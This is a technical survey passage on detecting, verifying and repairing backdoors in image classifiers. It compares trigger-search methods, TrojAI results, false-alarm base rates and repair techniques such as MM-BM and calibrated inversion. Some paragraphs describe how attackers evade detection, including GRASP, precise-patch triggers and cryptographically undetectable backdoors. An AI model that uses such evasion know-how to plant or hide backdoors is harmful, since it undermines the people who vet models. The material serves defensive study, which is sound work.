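UMD (2023) checks whether the trigger found for one pair of classes also works on other pairs. It then groups the pairs whose triggers transfer to one another and tests whether those triggers, taken together, are unusually small.

With this grouping, UMD doesn't fix in advance how many pairs may have a backdoor, which solves the problem that makes the order-statistic test fail. UMD outperformed K-Arm and, unlike K-Arm, needs no labelled example networks to set a threshold. It does need enough ordinary pairs for comparison, so it can't replace expected transferability (ET) on a two-class task, which has only two pairs. UMD is also limited to the trigger formula used by the search that produced the triggers, so on its own it doesn't help with filters or warps.

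### Building a detector from a known attack

BEAGLE starts with images from an attack that someone has already detected. Cheng and colleagues assume that an analyst has the attacked network, about ten images with the trigger, about 100 clean images, and a generative network that can produce realistic images of the same kind. BEAGLE splits each image with the trigger into estimates of the original picture and the trigger, improving each in turn. It then groups the triggers into types, using one formula for local patches and another for changes to the whole image, and builds a search with suitable settings for each type.

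The analyst can't reliably test another network by pasting the recovered trigger onto its input images, because two backdoors of the same type may use different patterns. In the tests described at the start of this section, pasting the trigger classified between 55% and 83% of the networks correctly, while the searches built by BEAGLE classified between 88% and 98% correctly. Across 2,532 networks and ten attacks, BEAGLE's searches were about 90% accurate.

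A downstream user won't have the attacked images, but could run a search that an analyst has built and published. Like antivirus software, this approach can improve detection of known types of trigger, but somebody has to catch the first example of a new type before analysts can build a search for it.

### Results from TrojAI

The developers of these methods also ran most of the comparisons above. TrojAI, IARPA's programme on backdoor detection, provides more independent evidence, because evaluators ran the teams' detectors on networks the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives these results for trigger searches in the image-classification rounds. A detector that ranked every backdoored network above every clean one would have an AUC of 1.

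| Round | Purdue team's AUC | SRI team's AUC | Indiana team's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | not listed | not listed |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | not listed | 0.86 | not listed |

Reese and colleagues describe trigger search as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. But two teams that used this general approach in the same round scored 0.93 and 0.61, so results depend heavily on the details of the search.

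The teams also had help that a downstream user lacks. Cheng and colleagues explain that the organisers announced the trigger types, size range and possible positions before each round. Teams could also train on labelled example networks. One SRI detector, TopoTrigger, measures the shape and colour of each recovered trigger and feeds the results to a classifier trained on these networks. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example networks.

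A detector with a high AUC may still not classify individual networks reliably, because the user has to choose a threshold. Qiu and colleagues found this problem with MNTD, a meta-classifier that ranked networks well but was unreliable on individual ones.

TrojAI researchers also studied how an attacker might defeat the search. A search by gradient descent needs the network's output to change gradually as the candidate gets closer to the trigger. The GRASP attack alters how the output changes around images with the trigger, and it evaded gradient-based searches even though the trigger still worked. Attackers can also train an object detector, which locates and names things in a picture, to respond only to a very precise patch. Searches then often recover a trigger that works just 50% to 70% of the time. Clean object detectors also have patches that work more than half the time, so a success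 rate in that range doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

### No attack is hidden everywhere

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks by the traces they leave in the image, in the network's features and in its weights. None left consistently small traces in all three. WaNet hardly changes the image but can leave clear traces in the weights. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which were designed to hide among normal features, left small traces in the features but moderate ones elsewhere. Grond, which the attacker optimises to hide in the weights, needs a more noticeable change to the image.

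This supports running detectors that examine different things, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. Tajalli and colleagues had the trigger when they measured the traces, whereas a user has to find them without it. The result can also depend on the measure. For example, one attack puts its backdoor in a single channel of each layer, and that channel stands out on two measures of the weights but much less on a third.

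Making a backdoor harder to detect can make the attack less reliable. With 0.3% of the training set poisoned, Adap-Patch worked 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 3% of the time on CIFAR-100, while an ordinary BadNets patch worked at least 99.8% of the time on both. Failing to detect the Adap-Patch backdoor on CIFAR-100 would therefore matter little in practice.

The network's architecture also matters. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by how clearly their features stood out in three networks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.73 for two convolutional networks but only 0.35 for one of them and a vision transformer, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Some attacks worked much less well on the transformer, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, FeatureRE's results on convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers.

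Better searches can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can find.

### Which searches to run together

For a classifier with about ten classes, pairwise additive and patch searches are a sensible start. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of adding other methods. The numbers of searches and transfer tests follow from the procedures, and the false alarms are those reported for clean networks.

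| Addition | Triggers it helps with | Extra work for ten classes | False alarms | Usable with two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | Warps, triggers that vary by image | 27 seconds | 13% on CIFAR-10 | No |
| FeatureRE | Filters, warps, triggers that vary by image | A small image-altering network for each pair | 1 of 20 on CIFAR-10 | Possibly, tested with ten or more |
| Misclassification fraction | Visible objects that can appear anywhere | 450 searches with a fixed square | 0 of 9 | Possibly, tested with six or more |
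| UMD | Several targets | About 8,000 transfer tests | Depends on its outlier test | No |

MM-BD, which makes no assumption about the trigger, is the obvious first addition because it takes so little time. UMD also takes fairly little computation once the user has run a pairwise search. The user has to test each of the 90 triggers on images for the other 89 pairs, but each test needs only one pass through the network, while a search may need hundreds. FeatureRE covers the most additional kinds of trigger and is probably the best method to add if there is time for a longer inspection.

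The misclassification fraction is worth adding if an attacker could plausibly put an object in front of the camera, as with faces or road signs. It takes five times as many searches as an ordinary pairwise search. A user short of time could test only two of the five widths, but would then have to treat the published threshold with more caution, because it applies to the average over all five.

Each added detector also raises the chance of a false alarm. If MM-BD wrongly flags 13% of clean networks, FeatureRE wrongly flags 5%, and their errors are independent, 17% of clean networks will set off at least one detector. A third detector with a rate of 10% would bring this to 26%. Requiring two detectors to agree would sharply reduce false alarms, but it would also miss backdoors that only a specialised method detects. It is better to treat a single alarm as a reason to examine what that detector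 found. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the suspected source and target classes look alike, because natural similarity can set off several detectors at once.

MM-BD and UMD can't be used on two-class networks. The user can instead run ET with both its additive and patch searches, then run FeatureRE to look for filters and warps. ET's two searches together wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean two-class networks. If FeatureRE's false-positive rate were again 5%, and its errors were independent of ET's, the combined rate would be about 14%, but that figure isn't reliable until FeatureRE has been tested on clean two-class networks.

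## Checking an alarm and deciding what to do

An alarm means the inspection found signs that the classifier can be made to predict one class unusually easily. An attacker may have created this weakness, but clean classifiers can have it too. Before acting on an alarm, the user should consider the innocent explanations and how common they are.

### Why clean classifiers raise alarms

When Xiang and colleagues ran two-class tests of expected transferability (ET), all the false alarms came from the patch search. They suggest that in some classes a key feature fits inside a small mask, so a patch fitted to one image can copy that feature and also work on others. They say this explanation still needs testing.

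Two classes can also be naturally close. With the two TrojAI signs described earlier, a small pattern resembling one sign's symbol caused a false alarm.

Sometimes the recovered "trigger" is a picture of the target class. *Pick your Poison* gives an example from CIFAR-10, in which Neural Cleanse found a pattern that made a network label almost any image "airplane", although nobody had attacked that class. The pattern looked like an airplane, so the label was arguably correct for the altered images.

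Unusual training can also cause false alarms in detectors that don't search for a trigger. Wang and colleagues, who developed MM-BD, trained a clean CIFAR-10 network with an extra term that enlarged the maximum margin of one class. MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, lower than the 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for a network with a real backdoor and a balanced training set. An honest vendor would have no reason to train a network this way, but the comparison shows that an extreme p-value does not prove an attack.

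### Natural backdoors

Wang and colleagues use the term "intrinsic backdoor" for a pattern that works like a trigger in a clean classifier. One can arise when a feature is nearly identical in every image of a class, as a trigger is in every poisoned image. They write that intrinsic backdoors are hard to tell apart from planted ones, and that ruling them out in general is an open problem.

False alarms may be more common with some kinds of data than others. On classifiers for 3D point clouds, MM-BD wrongly flagged two of ten clean models and missed three of ten attacked ones, while on speech commands it classified all 20 models correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that intrinsic backdoors, which earlier work had found in clean point-cloud models, may explain the point-cloud results.

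A user who can get a second classifier for the same task, even one that nobody has vetted, can try the recovered pattern on it. If the pattern also works there, it is probably a natural feature rather than a planted trigger, because two unrelated attackers are unlikely to plant the same one. This reasoning fails if the vendors of both classifiers scraped the same poisoned images.

Whether a natural backdoor needs action depends on who controls the input. If strangers can put a sticker on a road sign or wear printed glasses in front of a camera, a small patch that works on most images is a security problem whether or not someone planted the backdoor. Replacing the classifier may not help, since another network trained on similar images could have the same weakness. If the images come from a hospital's own scanner, an outsider has little chance to add a pattern. But the backdoor can still cause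 mistakes without an attacker, for example if the network labels every scan with a small dark spot "diseased".

### How often an alarm is right

Most classifiers that a user inspects are presumably clean, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Nobody knows what share of downloadable models have backdoors. If it were 1 in 100, a set of 10,000 classifiers would contain 100 with backdoors and 9,900 clean ones.

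The patch search detected 103 of 105 backdoored classifiers and wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 classifiers were backdoored, the search would flag 98 of the backdoored ones and 956 of the clean ones. About 9% of its alarms (98 of 1,054) would be correct.

The additive search detected 136 of 145 backdoored classifiers and raised no false alarms in 145 tests, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.1%. That figure is 3/145, because 3/n is a standard approximate upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the rate of something that never happens in n independent trials. If 100 of 10,000 classifiers were backdoored, the search would flag about 94 of them and, at that limit, at most about 205 clean ones, so an alarm would be right at least about 31% of the time.

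The result depends heavily on the assumed share of backdoored models:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Patch alarm is right | Additive alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | at least 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | at least 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | at least 83% |

All these figures hold only if the search matches the attacker's trigger type, as it did in the tests. If half of the backdoored models had patch triggers and the patch search missed the rest, a patch alarm at 1 in 100 would be right only about 5% of the time.

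A single patch alarm on a model from an ordinary source is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. An alarm from a second check that flags backdoored models ten times as often as clean ones would raise the probability of a backdoor from 9% to about 51%, if the two checks' errors were independent. The errors are seldom fully independent, because one natural feature can set off several checks.

### Following up an alarm

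The user should first repeat the search from new starting points. If the same class stands out each time, the alarm is unlikely to be an accident of one run. With ET, the size of the score also helps in judging the alarm. In tests on three multi-class datasets, the clean classifiers' largest scores were 0, 0.004 and 0.27, while the attacked classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.99. A score that moves between 0.48 and 0.53 from run to run is much less convincing than one that stays near 0.9.

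The next step is to test the recovered pattern on clean images that the search did not use, as described earlier. But a natural feature will also pass this test and turn up again in new searches, as the aeroplane pattern probably would.

The user should also look at the pattern, enlarged and pasted onto several images. If the pattern resembles the target class or a distinctive part of it, a natural explanation becomes more likely. A meaningless coloured square that works wherever it is pasted is harder to explain without an attack. A shapeless pattern is not evidence either way, for the reasons given earlier.

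After a patch search raises an alarm, the user can check it with a second search that uses the additive embedding function. If this search also raises an alarm for the same target class, the case for a backdoor is much stronger, because the additive search raised no false alarms in the two-class tests. Finding nothing is little reason to dismiss the patch alarm, because additive searches miss most patch triggers.

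Finally, the user can apply a check that doesn't recover a trigger. *Model X-ray* (2024) examines the boundaries between classes, using only the labels that the classifier outputs. The user takes three clean images A, B and C and mixes them in many proportions:

x = a · A + b · B + c · C, where a, b and c are at least 0 and add up to 1

Each mixture is a point in a triangle with the three original images at its corners. Colouring every point by its predicted class produces a map. In a backdoored network, the areas belonging to the clean images shrink and the target class takes up much more of the space around them. The method measures the size of the clean areas and how concentrated the labels are, and it can identify the target class if the attack sends all other classes to one target.

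This check doesn't depend on an embedding function, so its errors may overlap less with those of a trigger search. They could still overlap, because a class with an easily copied feature might also take up a large part of the map.

### Comparing the classifier with a repaired copy

A natural feature should work on any good classifier for the task, while a trigger should stop working once the backdoor is gone. *Pick your Poison* uses this difference in a method called calibrated trigger inversion:

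1. Copy the suspect classifier and repair the copy with a small set of trusted, labelled images, in case it has a backdoor.
2. For each class t, search for a pattern that makes the original output t while the repaired copy still gives the correct label y.
3. Put the pattern into separate test images and compare how the two networks respond.

The search minimises the sum of two losses:

−log p_original(t | x′) − log p_repaired(y | x′)

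A backdoor trigger can make both losses small, but an aeroplane pattern makes only the first one small, because the repaired copy also labels the image "airplane".

A sensible score is the share of test images that the original assigns to t, minus the share that the repaired copy assigns to t. If a trigger works on 98% of images before the repair and 4% after it, the score is 0.94. If an aeroplane pattern works on 97% before and 93% after, the score is 0.04. The published pseudocode instead subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy on the correct labels. Taken literally, this would give a perfect trigger a score of 1 − 1 = 0, so this line is worth checking before implementing the method.

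The repair fine-tunes the copy to classify the trusted images correctly, keep its weights close to the original's, and shift its internal features for each class in new directions. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with 500 images reduced the success rate of six attacks to 4% or less and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Calibrated inversion detected more attacks than Neural Cleanse did, but it is far from conclusive. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.76 for the six attacks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it was at least 0.95 for four attacks, but only 0.63 for WaNet and 0.55 for an attack with an adversarially designed trigger. If the repair fails, the trigger works on both copies, so the method can misclassify a backdoor as a natural feature. A high score is therefore stronger evidence for an alarm than a low score is against it.

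Class subspace orthogonalization, the 2025 method mentioned earlier, uses a few clean images of a class to suppress that class's natural features while optimising the detection statistic. This should remove most of a clean class's score but leave the part of a target class's score that comes from the trigger.

### Discarding the model or restricting its use

If the alarm survives these checks, the simplest response is to discard the model. This needs no images, but the user has to find a replacement and inspect that too. If a replacement is easy to get, it makes sense to discard the model long before the evidence is conclusive.

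A user without a replacement can keep the classifier and have a person check only its outputs for the target class before anyone relies on them. Wang and colleagues point out that its other predictions may still be trustworthy. This approach needs no images and leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, but the trigger still works.

Having a person check every output in the suspected target class would mean reviewing about a tenth of the outputs in a task with ten equally common classes, and about half with two. If the target class is "healthy", a person would have to review every scan that the classifier labels healthy. This approach also depends on the inspection having found every target class.

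### Repairing the classifier

Repair aims to make the network label images correctly when the trigger is present, without losing much accuracy on clean images. One way is to unlearn the recovered trigger. The user adds it to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the network on them. ET returns a separate pattern for each image, so the user would first run a group search for the flagged class to get a single trigger.

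Unlearning works poorly if the recovered trigger is imprecise. It teaches the network to ignore the features in the recovered pattern, so an attacker's trigger that activates the backdoor through other features can still work. In *Pick your Poison*, unlearning with Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 13%, but an attack that blends its trigger into the image still worked 72% of the time. With five times as many images, the blended trigger worked 79% of the time. With 500 images, ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights did at least as well as unlearning against all six attacks.

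MM-BM, the repair method that accompanies MM-BD, limits neuron activations because triggers often drive some neurons far above their usual activation. The user gives each neuron an upper limit z and replaces its activation a with min(a, z). In convolutional layers, all the neurons that share a filter share a limit. MM-BM doesn't need a recovered trigger or a target class.

The limits start high enough to have no effect. The program then lowers them by minimising

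average of (capped logit − original logit)² over the clean images and classes + λ · (sum of the layers' limit norms)

The first term keeps the logits for clean images close to their original values, and the second pushes the limits down. The program adjusts λ so that the capped network still classifies at least 95% of the clean images correctly. The weights never change, so the user can remove the limits.

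Wang and colleagues compared MM-BM with three other repairs on ten sets of backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, two of which used the faint chessboard trigger. Fine-pruning combines the pruning and fine-tuning described earlier. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activations. The table shows averages of their published results.

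| Repair | Clean images per class | Attack success, chessboard | Attack success, other triggers | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 96% | 91.4% |
| Unlearning the Neural Cleanse trigger | 500 | 39% | 44% | 86.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 500 | 42% | 78% | 91.2% |
| NAD | 250 | 3% | 4% | 84.8% |
| MM-BM | 20 | 99% | 7% | 89.4% |
| MM-BM | 500 | 54% | 2% | 90.1% |

MM-BM is the obvious choice for a user with few images, except against the chessboard trigger, which raises activations only slightly above those of clean images and so is hardly affected by MM-BM's activation limits. The additive search is good at finding such triggers, so if it returns a faint pattern spread over the whole image, the user should not rely on MM-BM alone. Fine-pruning after MM-BM greatly reduced the success rate of all the attacks. MM-BM also works when every class is a target. In that case, it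 reduced the attack success rate to 1.7%, with a clean accuracy of 89.3%.

NAD's results depend on how much accuracy the user will give up. *Pick your Poison* required a repair to stop after losing two percentage points of accuracy. Under that limit, NAD left a patch attack on CIFAR-10 with a 98% success rate, even with 250 images per class. The NAD result in the table used the same number of images but lost almost seven points.

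A user with about 250 images per class has better options. Iwahana and colleagues add the hidden-layer shift that their detector found for the target class and fine-tune the network to keep giving the correct label despite it. On CIFAR-10, this lowered average attack success from 99.7% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that doesn't need to know the target class, did slightly better, with 2.0% attack success and 92.9% clean accuracy. But on traffic signs, FT-SAM left average attack success at 34.1%, compared with 2.4% for the shift method.

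The user can't measure the success rate of a trigger they have never seen, so they can't directly confirm that a repair worked. They can, however, plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model, repair the copy, and measure how often the trigger still works. This helps them choose good settings for the repair, as *Pick your Poison* did for each repair it tested, but the unknown backdoor may be harder to remove than the planted one. Retesting the recovered pattern after the repair is also worthwhile, but it only shows whether that pattern still works.

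### What a negative result means

If the inspection raises no alarm, a backdoor of the kind it searched for is less likely than before. The additive search missed 9 of 145 attacks. At that rate, if 1 in 100 models has a backdoor and every trigger is additive, about 1 in 1,600 of the models that pass will still have one.

That figure gets much worse if some attackers use warps or other triggers that the search always misses. If a fifth of the backdoors use such triggers, then out of 10,000 models, 25 backdoored ones would pass, 20 of them because of their trigger type, and the risk would be about 1 in 400. Repeating the additive search more carefully could catch at most five of those 25. Adding a detector that covers other triggers could catch more.

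Even a suitable search can miss the trigger. In a CIFAR-100 example from Xiang and colleagues, the recovered pattern looked nothing like the attacker's, and ET stayed below 1/2.

Detection is also harder when few training images are poisoned. In *Pick your Poison*, five poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 produced a trigger that worked 69% of the time. Calibrated inversion had an AUC of 0.56 on these networks, barely better than guessing. With 20 poisoned images, the trigger worked 99% of the time and the AUC rose to 0.80.

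However, lightly poisoned networks are easier to repair. Removing a backdoor planted with ten images lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two for one planted with 2,000. A user who can accept a small loss may want to repair a classifier even if it passes inspection. Repair is less useful against an attacker who controls the whole training process. One such attack, which confined the backdoor to a small, random subset of the network's weights, still worked at least 75% of the time after repair. Calibrated inversion also detected it poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.66.
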